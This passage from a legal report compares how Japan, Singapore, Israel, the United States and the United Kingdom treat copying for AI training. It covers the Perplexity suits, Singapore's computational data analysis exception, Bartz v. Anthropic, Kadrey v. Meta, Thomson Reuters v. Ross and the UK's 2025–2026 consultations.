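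Nikkei and Asahi allege that Perplexity had been copying and storing their articles, and showing the copied content to users, since at least June 2024. Hogan Lovells' *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* reports that the newspapers also accuse Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt and attributing inaccurate summaries to them. Perplexity disputes the claims. The suits were still pending in May 2026, according to the OECD's *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026).

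These cases may have little bearing on training, because they concern a search service that retrieves articles and uses them in its answers, which the committee treated separately. If a company copies articles into a searchable database to output parts of their expression, it has an enjoyment purpose and cannot use Article 30-4. It would have to rely on Article 47-5, under which the extracts must be minor and incidental to the analysis. Ueno's example of a service that meets this test is a plagiarism checker that displays matching passages. A news summary that replaces the article is harder to call incidental. If the Tokyo court agrees with the committee, Perplexity could lose without any developer's training becoming unlawful.

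Since the guidance came out, the Agency has focused on getting creators and publishers to talk with AI companies. It set up a network in which 43 organisations have taken part. The network had met privately six times when the Japan Copyright Office described it. One member, the Japan Academic Association for Copyright Clearance, has started to sell licences for AI uses. Some companies therefore pay for material even though Japan's exception is very broad, perhaps because a licence can cover search and output as well as training.

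Chambers' *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works* describes an unresolved debate in Japan about whether a website's terms of use can forbid copying that copyright law allows. A developer that accepted such terms might be safe from a copyright claim but still face a claim for breach of contract.

### Singapore's exception for computational data analysis

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021, which came into force on 21 November 2021, allows copying for "computational data analysis", its term for text and data mining. Section 243 defines the term, and section 244 sets the conditions for copying. When the bill was before parliament, the Second Minister for Law said that the exception would cover training an AI program for both commercial and non-commercial purposes.

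Section 243 describes two kinds of analysis. The first uses a computer program to identify, extract and analyse information from a work. The second uses the work as an example of a type of information to improve how a program handles that type. The Act's example is using images to train a program to recognise images. Because the definition uses the word "includes", other kinds of analysis may also qualify.

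A copyright owner could still argue that generative training is not computational data analysis. The same minister told parliament that such analysis treats works as data points and does not use their expressive nature. A language model learns from word choice and word order, which are how authors express themselves. The Singapore Academy of Law (2026), a body for the country's legal profession, rejected this argument in its report *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception*. Section 243 does not limit the analysis to the unprotected parts of a work, and a program could hardly learn to recognise images without using what is expressive in them. Singapore's courts also cannot use a minister's speech to contradict the clear words of a statute.

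The Academy's argument is strong because generative training closely fits the second definition. A developer uses each text as an example to improve a program that handles text. The argument's weakness is that the Act's illustration is about recognising images, and its drafters may not have considered programs that generate them.

A developer must meet five conditions to rely on section 244:

1. It makes the copy for computational data analysis, or to prepare the work for it.
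2. It does not use the copy for anything else.
3. It does not supply the copy to anyone else, except to verify its results or for collaborative research or study related to the analysis.
4. It has lawful access to the material it copies.
5. That material is not itself an infringing copy, subject to some exceptions.

The first condition covers cleaning a dataset and converting it to tokens, because both prepare the works for analysis. Some Singapore lawyers have asked whether a tokenised text is an "adaptation", since copyright owners control adaptation separately and section 244 does not mention it. The Academy doubts that it is, because a list of token numbers is not a translation into another language. The second condition would be a problem for a permanent general-purpose library like Anthropic's, even if the company had bought every book in it.

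Singapore limits the sharing of copies much more strictly than Japan does. A Singaporean organisation could not rely on section 244 to publish an archive of copied web pages for anyone to download, so each developer may have to collect its own data. The exception for collaborative research helps partners in a joint project but probably not unrelated users of the same dataset.

Under the Act's two illustrations, a person does not have **lawful access** if they get around a paywall or breach a database's terms of use. The condition is easier to meet on open websites. If a developer copies a free article and the publisher later puts it behind a paywall, the developer can keep analysing its copy, because access only has to be lawful at the time of copying. Getting around a paywall for commercial gain can also be a crime, and the exception is not a defence.

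Two exceptions weaken the condition on infringing copies. A developer can still qualify if it did not know that its source was infringing. Creative First, a critic of the Singapore law, complains that this favours people who do not try hard to find out. It also points to an exception for cases where infringing copies are necessary for a purpose prescribed by the government. Neither exception would clearly help a company that knowingly downloaded a shadow library.

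Under Singapore's **ban on contract override**, in section 187, a contract cannot prevent or limit computational data analysis, even indirectly, and any term that would do so is void to that extent. A database publisher can charge for a subscription, but it cannot limit the subscriber's analysis of its content to non-commercial purposes. A clause requiring written permission before any copying is probably void too. Under section 188, a publisher cannot escape the exception by choosing a foreign law for the contract mainly for that purpose. EU law protects only scientific research under Article 3 from contract override, while Singapore also protects companies training commercial models.

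Singapore gives no legal effect to robots.txt. The Academy considered changing this but did not recommend it. It saw some advantages, since owners could show their works to the public while controlling who copies them, and crawlers can follow a simple instruction more easily than a contract. But website operators might block AI training by default, which would undermine the exception. It would also be strange to enforce an instruction in a text file when the same instruction would be void in a contract.

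### The Academy's proposed reforms

The Academy held a roundtable with copyright owners and developers in August 2025 and published its report in January 2026. The Academy accepted the government's decision to allow commercial training and examined whether the statute implements it. The report's two recommendations concern outsourcing and access in breach of contract.

The illustration about database terms may not make **access in breach of contract** unlawful. Section 244 requires "lawful" access, but breaking a contract is a private wrong, which Singapore law does not generally treat as unlawful. Singapore's courts also regard illustrations in statutes as examples, which cannot widen the rule they illustrate. A developer could therefore break a database's terms to get its content and still claim lawful access. In Asia IP's *Computational data analysis exception in Singapore’s Copyright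 Act 2021 a game changer*, the legal director of Singapore's intellectual property office had explained the law as if the illustration settled the matter.

The Academy recommends an amendment stating that access in breach of a contract is not lawful access, unless section 187 makes the breached term void. This would fix the drafting, but the Academy concedes that it is difficult to distinguish valid rules about access from void restrictions on analysis. A publisher may regulate access to its website but may not restrict analysis, and a person cannot copy a page online without accessing it. A term that forbids visiting the site with a bot could therefore be either kind. The distinction would matter more under the amendment, because a developer who breached a valid access term would face a copyright claim as well as a contract claim.

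Outsourcing is a problem because section 244 is written for a person who both copies and analyses the works. Suppose a hospital hires a consultancy to train a model on medical journals that the hospital can lawfully read. The hospital may copy the articles, but sending them to the consultancy counts as supplying them to another person. The hospital could argue that the two are doing collaborative research, or that it is still carrying out the analysis itself because it chooses the data and checks the results. The Academy thinks these arguments have some force but finds no clear support for them in the section's wording. Giving the contractor access to copies on the hospital's own servers might avoid the problem, since the hospital would not be sending any copies. The Academy recommends allowing supply to a contractor that does the analysis on the customer's behalf.

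The Academy decided against requiring developers to stop their models from reproducing training works. It argued that owners can already sue over infringing output, and that such requirements would quickly go out of date and would burden small Singaporean developers more than large foreign ones. This reasoning depends on owners being able to find infringing outputs and afford to sue over them, which is more realistic for a film studio than for a photographer.

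Singapore protects works from other countries that have joined the Berne Convention or the World Trade Organization, and the Academy concludes that the section 244 exception applies to them as it does to local works. A developer can therefore copy a Hungarian news article under the exception, provided it makes the copy in Singapore.

### Israel's opinion on fair use

Israel's Justice Ministry published its opinion on 18 December 2022, less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The opinion addressed a practical problem for developers, who almost always use other people's works because machine learning needs so much material, but did not know whether this was legal (Peled, 2023, *Can Copyrighted Content be Used for Machine Learning?*).

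The opinion rests mainly on section 19 of Israel's Copyright Act, which allows fair use for purposes such as research, private study, criticism and news reporting. Israeli courts weigh essentially the same factors as US courts, because Israel modelled section 19 on American law.

According to Band, an American copyright lawyer, the ministry reasoned that creating a training database counts as study and research, and that the use is "transformative", a term US courts apply to uses that give a work a new purpose or character. The ministry relied on American decisions, including *Authors Guild v. Google*, which concerned Google's scanning of books for a search engine. The comparison is reasonable for systems that classify or search, but less convincing for a model that writes text competing with the books it learned from, since a book search engine helps readers find the originals.

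The ministry also mentioned two narrower exceptions. Section 22 of the Act, on incidental uses, will apply to some machine learning projects (Ravia and Hammer, 2022, *Israeli Ministry of Justice Opines on Fair Use of Copyrighted Content*). An exception for transient copies may apply if the developer deletes the material once training ends. Many developers keep their datasets to train the next model, so most of them would need to rely on fair use.

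According to Herzog's *Ministry of Justice Opinion on the Use of Copyrighted Works* (2023), the opinion covers only the learning process and does not protect what a model produces. It also excludes "exceptional cases" of training. An obvious candidate would be a model trained only on one novelist's books to sell substitutes for them, because the developer would struggle with the factor on the work's potential market.

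Even for ordinary training, an opinion protects a developer less than a statute does. If an author sues in Israel, a judge will apply the Copyright Act to the facts and may disagree with the ministry. In Singapore, a developer that proves it met the conditions of section 244 has a defence that the judge must accept. Gornitzky, an Israeli law firm, says it is unusual to issue a general statement on fair use in advance. It also warns that the opinion is only a guideline and that future legislation could differ from it.

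No Israeli court has tested the opinion. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* reports no copyright decisions about AI in Israel and no pending cases. An Israeli judge hearing the first case would probably look at recent American rulings on generative AI, which came after the ministry's 2022 opinion, though developers could take some comfort from the absence of lawsuits so far.

### How free are these countries for training?

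The best-known description of Japan is "machine learning paradise". WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* credits it to Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, but Ueno was using almost the same phrase in 2017. Ueno has since stressed that the phrase describes only training and does not excuse infringing output. *Japan's Text and Data Mining (TDM) Copyright Exception for AI Training* (Stephens, 2024) disputes the cruder claim that Japan sacrificed copyright owners to win the race to develop generative AI.

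The label "broad permissions" fits best when a developer trains a general-purpose model on open websites. In the EU, the developer must leave out every page with a valid opt-out. In Japan and Singapore, it can generally copy those pages, and the Israeli ministry's reasoning supports the same result. This is a substantial advantage because developers get much of their training text from web scrapes.

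For other kinds of training, the most permissive country depends on what the developer wants to do. A company with a pirated library would prefer Japan, which does not require lawful access. A company that wants to imitate one manga artist would face less legal risk in Singapore, because section 244 has no enjoyment test or proviso about harm to the owner. Singapore is also safer for a company whose database subscription forbids mining. An organisation that wants to distribute a dataset of complete works would do better in Japan. Israel might allow any of these uses under fair use, but a developer would need a court ruling to be certain.

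Some scholars have called Singapore a "safe harbour" for AI development. The Academy finds some support for this but adds that the exception does not protect a company that deploys a model whose output infringes copyright. A developer that trains a model in Singapore probably could not use the exception as a defence to a copyright claim in another country.

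## Fair use in the United States

A developer that trains a model on unlicensed copyrighted works in the United States relies on section 107 of the Copyright Act, which permits fair use and lists four factors for judges to weigh. Congress wrote the section in 1976 and based it on older court decisions. Fair use is a defence, so a developer sued by a copyright owner has to prove that its copying was fair.

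Two trial judges in San Francisco applied section 107 to language models in June 2025, two days apart. Each ruled for the developer on training, but they disagreed about which harms to authors count. In September 2026, in a case about a legal search engine, the first appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the company that did the training.

### What the four factors ask about training

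Judges have to consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the copier took
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value

To assess the **purpose** of a use, judges ask whether it was transformative, meaning that it gave the work a new purpose or character. Google's book scanning was transformative because the search engine showed people which books contained a phrase without letting them read the books. In 2023 the Supreme Court made this harder to prove in a case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol had based on a photograph. Warhol's style was new, but his foundation had licensed the portrait to illustrate a magazine about Prince, and photographers sell their pictures for the same purpose. AI developers compare training to Google's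 scanning, but copyright owners reject the comparison because a chatbot can compete with the books it learned from.

The **nature of the work** rarely decides a case. Novels and songs get stronger protection than news reports or manuals, so this factor usually favours novelists.

Training normally copies whole works, which usually counts against the copier. Courts are more tolerant if the purpose requires copying all of a work, and they also consider how much of it reaches the public. A developer that stops its chatbot from reproducing the text of books therefore has a better defence for the copies it made in training.

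The sharpest disagreements concern market harm, because a model could harm an author in several ways. It might output passages that people read instead of buying the author's book. The developer might avoid paying for a training licence. Or the model might produce so many new books on the same subjects that readers stop finding the old ones. This third harm, called market dilution, can occur even if the model doesn't copy any sentences in its output.

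If the Californian developer in the dolphin example had trained its model at home, it could point out that the article was factual and that its chatbot serves thousands of purposes besides local news. The Hungarian publisher would reply that the developer copied the whole article and that people now ask the chatbot about Lake Balaton instead of visiting the publisher's website. A judge would want evidence of those lost visits and would have to decide whether they resulted from training or from the chatbot fetching the article from the web.

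In a pre-publication report on training released in May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office considered all four fair use factors and concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. In the Office's view, training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, but how transformative depends on what the developer does with the model. The easiest case to defend is research on a model that nobody can use to replace the original works. The hardest is commercial training on a vast number of works, especially pirated ones, to produce content that competes with them.

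The Office also rejected the comparison with a person who learns from reading. It reasoned that a person remembers books imperfectly and writes at human speed, whereas a developer makes exact copies and its model can write almost instantly. The Office accepted all three kinds of market harm, while conceding that dilution was untested. Its report doesn't bind courts, and the judges who ruled the following month each rejected part of it.

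### Training and piracy in Bartz v. Anthropic

Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 in the suit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought against Anthropic. He considered three uses of their books separately.

Alsup held that training the models behind Claude was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He compared the model to a person who reads widely and then writes something different. The authors argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that they could say the same about teaching schoolchildren to write well, and that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. He accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to that market.

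Anthropic cut the bindings off printed books it had bought, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. The scanning was fair use because each digital copy replaced a printed one that Anthropic owned, and it did not pass the files on to anyone else.

Alsup held that the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had kept the downloaded files permanently, including books it had decided not to train on, and each file replaced a copy it could have bought. Anthropic later bought some of the same books in print, but Alsup held that this might reduce the damages without excusing the earlier downloading. He also doubted that a company could justify downloading pirated copies even if it immediately used them for training and then deleted them.

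This ruling gives developers a strong incentive to buy books. Under it, buying a second-hand paperback, scanning it and training on the scan is fair use, even if the author objects. An author in the EU could prevent the same commercial training with a valid opt-out.

In July 2025 Alsup let the three authors represent the owners of other books in Anthropic's pirated library. This class action greatly increased the damages Anthropic could owe for piracy, because US law allows statutory damages, which an owner can claim without proving a loss. They normally range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The settlement eventually covered about 482,000 books, far fewer than the number of files, partly because of duplicates and partly because the class included only books with a timely US copyright registration. For that many books,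 the ordinary minimum would have been about $360 million and the maximum about $72 billion.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), authors and publishers will receive about $3,000 a book and have claimed about 91% of the books. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest known in a US copyright case and reports that the judge rejected objections that it was too small.

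Anthropic paid the $3,000 per book because of how it obtained the books. It had already won on training, so the sum is not the price of training on a book, though people sometimes cite it that way. The sum is four times the ordinary statutory minimum and far more than most books cost in a shop. It is also a poor guide to what a licence would cost, because a company facing a possible bill in the tens of billions will pay a lot to avoid a trial. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. It covers only past conduct and leaves authors free to sue over Claude's output.

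Because the parties settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning in this case. Other judges may follow or ignore it, and one in the same district has already disagreed with part of it.

### Market dilution in Kadrey v. Meta

On 25 June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had discussed licences with publishers, then downloaded books from shadow libraries and used them to train its Llama models. Like Alsup, Chhabria found the training highly transformative. But he treated market harm as the most important factor and considered three kinds of it.

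The authors first argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular because an owner loses a fee only if the law requires the developer to pay one, which was the question before the court.

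Chhabria thought plaintiffs could win many cases with the third version, market dilution. A person using a language model can produce a competing book with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity a writer needs. Chhabria expected the effect to vary with the type of work. Generated detective stories would probably not hurt sales of Agatha Christie, but they might stop readers from noticing the next Agatha Christie. He called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren inapt, because teaching children to write does not give one person the means to produce countless competing works.

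The thirteen authors lost because they had barely made this argument and had no evidence for it, while Meta's expert analysis found no effect of Llama on sales of their books. Chhabria stressed that the judgment established only that these authors had made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful. He wrote that copying protected works to train generative models without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances". The suit was not a class action, so Meta's victory applied only to these thirteen authors, and all others could still sue.

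Chhabria's theory has some support in the statute, which requires courts to consider the effect of "the use" on the market and does not limit that effect to sales lost to copies. The theory also fits the economics of generated text better than Alsup's comparison does. The main objection is that copyright protects an author's expression, and a new detective novel that borrows only the genre takes none of it. Most members of Japan's expert committee relied on the same principle when they decided that imitating an illustrator's style does not remove the training exception.

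Dilution would also be difficult to prove. An author would have to show that generated books reduced sales, which also depend on reviews, fashion and luck. Meta could then argue that a model trained only on licensed and public-domain books would have produced a similar number of competing books. The author would need to show how much the unlicensed books improved the model's ability to compete. This would be easier for publishers of large numbers of similar works, such as travel guides or stock music, than for a single novelist.

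The two judges also treated pirated sources differently. Alsup treated Anthropic's library as a separate use with its own purpose. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were for, and because he found the training transformative, he found the downloading transformative too. He considered the piracy relevant, but it did not defeat Meta's fair use defence. Meta still faced a claim that it had shared pirated books with others while downloading them, since the file-sharing software it used can upload as well as download.

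The two decisions conflict less than they first appear to, because Alsup was ruling on a permanent library that also contained books Anthropic never trained on. But his doubts about piracy went further than that library, and Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion even though it had won on training. A developer therefore cannot assume that the next judge will follow Chhabria on piracy.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

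The dispute between Thomson Reuters and Ross Intelligence began before chatbots were widely used. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions. The decisions are free of copyright, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each decision. Ross was building a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from decisions, and it needed examples of questions and good answers.

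A contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross Intelligence. Writing for the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained that each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, which LegalEase labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passages were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore benefited from both the Westlaw editors' wording and their work in matching each point of law to a passage.

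In 2023 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge temporarily hearing the case as a trial judge, left the question of fair use to a jury. In February 2025 he revised that opinion and rejected the defence without a trial (Bibas, 2025). He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the underlying decisions, and found that any reasonable juror would have to conclude that the contractor had copied 2,243 of them. He also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, which Alsup and Chhabria later refused to do. The ruling covered only non-generative AI. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called the technology a niche application but noted that attention was already turning to what the decision meant for generative models.

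On appeal, Ross relied on the same court's April 2026 decision about UpCodes, a website that republished technical standards that governments had adopted into their building codes. The court had found that this was probably fair use, even though UpCodes had copied the standards word for word, because it was telling people what the law was. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, that precedent could help either side, because UpCodes had won partly for lack of proof that it took customers from the standards' owner. Thomson Reuters had better evidence of harm. Ross also conceded at the hearing that its product and Westlaw were the same to a user "at some level".

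The Third Circuit ruled against Ross on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". They held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose while trying to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised its product as an alternative at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

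Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote. The court accepted that training was "arguably" a slightly different use, but treated it as an intermediate step towards a rival research service. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court called the use "minimally transformative at best". Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it returned existing passages rather than creating new expression.

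In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the Authors Alliance, which supports authors who want their work to be widely available, argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine and did "a disservice to fair use". Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea. This is a serious objection to protecting headnotes, because an editor who has to summarise a legal rule accurately, often in the court's own words, has few ways to word it. The court answered that editors still choose which points to cover and which facts to include. If the Authors Alliance is right about merger, Ross should have won without needing fair use.

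The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, applied the ruling to chatbots in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). The strongest support for the title's claim is the opinion's treatment of training as an intermediate step. If judges look beyond training to the product it serves, a developer cannot win just by showing that its model learns patterns. It must also explain why the finished product serves a different purpose from the works used to train the model.

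That is a problem for only some generative products. A company that trains a music generator on songs and sells the results as background music is in a position close to Ross's. A general chatbot's position is much less similar, because most people do not use it as a substitute for any particular book. The decision also concerned a search engine that wrote nothing, so it would be odd to read it as settling how courts should treat systems that write new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected parties to test the reasoning in the pending AI suits almost immediately.

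### The suits against OpenAI

One of the most important pending cases combines suits by authors, newspapers and other owners against OpenAI before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. In October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claim about ChatGPT's output because a jury could find its detailed summaries of novels such as *A Game of Thrones* too similar to the books. He did not decide fair use. By September 2026 the case was approaching summary judgment, the stage at which Alsup and Chhabria ruled.

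On 1 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice filed a statement asking Stein, in effect, to hold that training language models is fair use. The department argued that training is highly transformative and that courts should judge it separately from any infringing output (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). Sag thinks the department mostly got it right. The department also called market dilution a "deeply flawed" theory (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*) and argued that having to pay for licences would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

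Stein does not have to follow the Justice Department's statement, and it contradicts the Copyright Office's report on dilution. Ross cited the statement to the Third Circuit before that court ruled. Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, and Ross lost a few weeks later. Ross's loss is weak evidence of how other judges will treat the statement, because the department was writing about language models and Ross had built a search engine.

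### Training in the United States without a licence

A developer in the United States does not need anyone's permission to start training, but no public authority can give it a binding assurance that its plan is lawful. It has to predict how a judge will weigh the fair use factors, possibly years later. Such predictions can be unreliable. In the Ross case, the same judge reached different conclusions about the same facts in 2023 and 2025. The suit began in 2020, and Ross closed in early 2021, saying that the litigation had prevented it from raising money. The appeals court ruled more than five years after Ross closed, a wait that a large company could have afforded.

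Statutory damages and class actions make it expensive for a company to wrongly predict that its use is fair. Thirteen authors sued Meta, while Anthropic faced a class action on behalf of the owners of about 482,000 books, although both companies had downloaded pirated books on a very large scale. A court may refuse to certify a class if the owners' circumstances differ too much, and fair use often depends on such differences. Piracy claims are better suited to a class action because the company treated all the books the same way.

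Copyright owners can recover statutory damages only for works they registered with the U.S. Copyright Office in time. Large American publishers usually register their books, while bloggers and photographers often do not register their work. The Hungarian publisher could sue in the United States without registering its dolphin article, but it would have to prove its actual losses or the developer's profits from that article. Either sum would probably be much smaller than the cost of the suit. Much of the open web is therefore less risky to copy than the size of the Anthropic settlement suggests.

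American copyright law also doesn't require developers to honour opt-outs. A developer can ignore a robots.txt entry and still argue fair use. In a suit by the publisher Ziff Davis, Judge Stein held in late 2025 that robots.txt is not a technical barrier under the law against circumventing copy protection, and compared it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Getting around a paywall or a login is riskier, because those measures do control access. An opt-out might still matter indirectly, because a publisher that opts out and sells training licences has better evidence of a licensing market. That evidence would help it before a judge who agrees with Judge Bibas or the Copyright Office that lost licences count as harm.

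Courts disagree about whether contract terms can forbid copying that would otherwise be fair use. In 1996, an appeals court enforced a software licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, although copyright did not protect the listings. In 2024, Judge Alsup refused to let the social network X use its terms to stop a company from scraping public posts, partly because X would have been creating its own private version of copyright. A company that has signed a database subscription is in a weaker position than one that crawls an open website.

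Developers cannot avoid an unfavourable appeals court by choosing where in the country to put their servers. Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where copyright owners can usually sue them, and the Third Circuit's decisions bind federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

American law is more generous than EU law to a developer that trains on open websites, because the developer can still claim fair use if a copyright owner objects. It is less predictable than the law of Japan or Singapore, where the developer can check most of the conditions in advance. Developers can reduce the risk by buying the books they train on and preventing their models from reproducing them, but neither precaution would protect them from an author who could prove market dilution to a judge who agreed with Chhabria.

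## The United Kingdom's narrow exception, and the six laws compared

A company that trains a commercial model in the UK needs a licence for nearly every protected work it copies. The UK has no general fair use doctrine, and its one exception written for text and data mining (TDM), which dates from 2014, covers only non-commercial research. A Conservative government announced a much wider exception in 2022, and a Labour government proposed one with an opt-out in 2024. Both backed down after protests from the creative industries, so the 2014 exception still applies.

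### What section 29A allows

Parliament added section 29A to the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* in 2014. It lets a person copy a work for "a computational analysis of anything recorded in the work", on four conditions:

1. The person has lawful access to the work.
2. The sole purpose of the analysis is non-commercial research.
3. The copy carries an acknowledgement of its source, unless this is impossible, for practical or other reasons.
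4. Nobody passes the copy on, or uses it for anything else, without the copyright owner's permission.

The second condition rules out commercial developers. According to the University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, a guide for researchers, section 29A excludes any purpose that is directly or indirectly profit-making. The test depends on the research, not on who does it, so a company could rely on section 29A for a non-commercial project. Article 3 of the EU directive covers only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. But a university that mines journals on behalf of a drug company would have more trouble in the UK than in the EU, because Article 3 requires scientific research but allows it to be commercial.

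The section is less clear about a research model that somebody later sells. It forbids using the copies for another purpose but does not mention models trained on them. RELX, a publisher and data company, asked the government for guidance stating that a developer must license the works before commercialising such a model. A developer could argue that it is selling the weights and no longer using the copies. That argument would fail if the weights contained copies, or if the developer had planned the sale from the start.

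The Intellectual Property Office's official guide, *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), explains that lawful access means already having the right to read the work. Researchers must still buy subscriptions, and publishers may take reasonable steps to protect their networks, as long as these do not unreasonably restrict mining. Contract terms that forbid copying allowed by section 29A are unenforceable, but this doesn't help commercial developers, because the section doesn't allow their copying.

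The UK exception also strictly bans researchers from sharing the copies they make. They can publish their code and findings but not the collection of texts they analysed, which makes their work harder to check. Singapore has a similar ban, with exceptions for verifying results and for collaborative research.

The non-commercial limit came from the EU. Stevens & Bolton's *Fair dealing v fair use* explains that Britain's older research exception was open to commercial users until October 2003, when the UK narrowed it in response to a 2001 EU directive. The EU has since allowed commercial mining through Article 4, but the UK left before it had to adopt that rule, so British law is now stricter than EU law on commercial mining.

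Some developers have cited another exception, section 28A, which covers temporary copies. The copies must be transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process, and have no economic significance of their own. A training dataset that a company stores and reuses would not qualify.

### The 2022 plan

In June 2022 the government announced plans to extend the TDM exception to any purpose, including commercial training. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception* (2022) treated this as the most interesting part of its decisions on AI and copyright. Owners could still have charged for access to their works but could not have opted out. The plan was therefore more generous to developers than Article 4, and closer to the law Singapore had brought into force the year before.

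Publishers and musicians objected that the plan would take away licensing income and give them nothing in return. In February 2023 the science minister, George Freeman, told MPs that the government would not proceed with it. Bristows' *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (July 2023) described the UK as at a competitive disadvantage in TDM. The Intellectual Property Office then tried to get both sides to agree a voluntary code of practice, but the talks had failed by early 2024.

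### The opt-out proposal

The Labour government that took office in 2024 opened a new consultation on 17 December and closed it on 25 February 2025. It offered four options, and in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) it published how many respondents had preferred each one:

| Option | Support |
| --- | --- |
| 0: leave the law as it is | 10% |
| 1: strengthen copyright so that all training needs a licence | 81% |
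| 2: a broad exception with no opt-out | Lowest of the four |
| 3: an exception with an opt-out, plus transparency duties | 3% |

The government had preferred option 3, which resembled Article 4. It received 11,520 responses, most of them from copyright owners and the creative industries. Many people sent in or adapted template letters, so the percentages reflect how well creators' organisations mobilised their supporters rather than public opinion. Musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John also joined the campaign (IBTimes UK, *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped*, 2026).

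The 3% figure is still informative because many AI companies did not want option 3 either. OpenAI and Anthropic argued for a broad exception. Google supported a modified opt-out with a separate exception for research. techUK, which represents technology firms, said some of its members saw option 3 as the minimum needed to keep the UK competitive.

Creators and developers made opposite predictions about the opt-out. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that individual creators could not opt out large numbers of works, and Sony Music argued that without a workable opt-out, option 3 was the same as option 2. Several developers predicted that opting out would be easy and that enough owners would do it to make the exception almost useless. OpenAI also feared that owners could opt out at any time, and that it would therefore have to recheck its training data before each new training run.

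Either prediction could have come true, because the effect of option 3 depended almost entirely on technical details of the opt-out that the government's consultation had left open. If owners could opt out easily, developers would still need licences for most valuable material, much as they do now, but if opting out was difficult, developers could use most of the open web for free.

Supporters of the existing law pointed to the licences copyright owners were already selling. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active talks. The Association of Independent Music reported that only a very few smaller AI developers had approached independent labels. This is evidence that owners can sell licences without a new law, but weak evidence that British copyright law creates the demand for them. The large AI companies told the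 government that they train their foundation models outside the UK, where other countries' laws determine whether they need a licence.

### The fight over the Data (Use and Access) Act

While the consultation was open, a government data bill was going through Parliament. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, led a campaign to amend the bill to require AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of this requirement several times in the first half of 2025, and the House of Commons removed it each time. Ministers argued that Parliament should not decide one part of the question before the government had considered the consultation responses.

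The Lords eventually gave way, and the bill became law on 19 June 2025 without the duty. As a compromise, the Act requires the government to report on how AI developers use copyright works and to produce an economic assessment of the four options (Fairhurst, 2026, *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*). Ministers had nine months from the day the Act passed to publish the report (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). They published both documents on 18 March 2026, the last day of that period.

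### The 2026 report and impact assessment

In the report, the government said that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It also decided against pursuing the broad exception for now, and left sections 28A and 29A as they were. It chose not to extend British copyright law to training done abroad, partly because some developers might then withdraw their models from the UK. The courts must decide whether a model trained abroad can itself be an infringing copy, and Getty Images has taken that question to the Court of Appeal.

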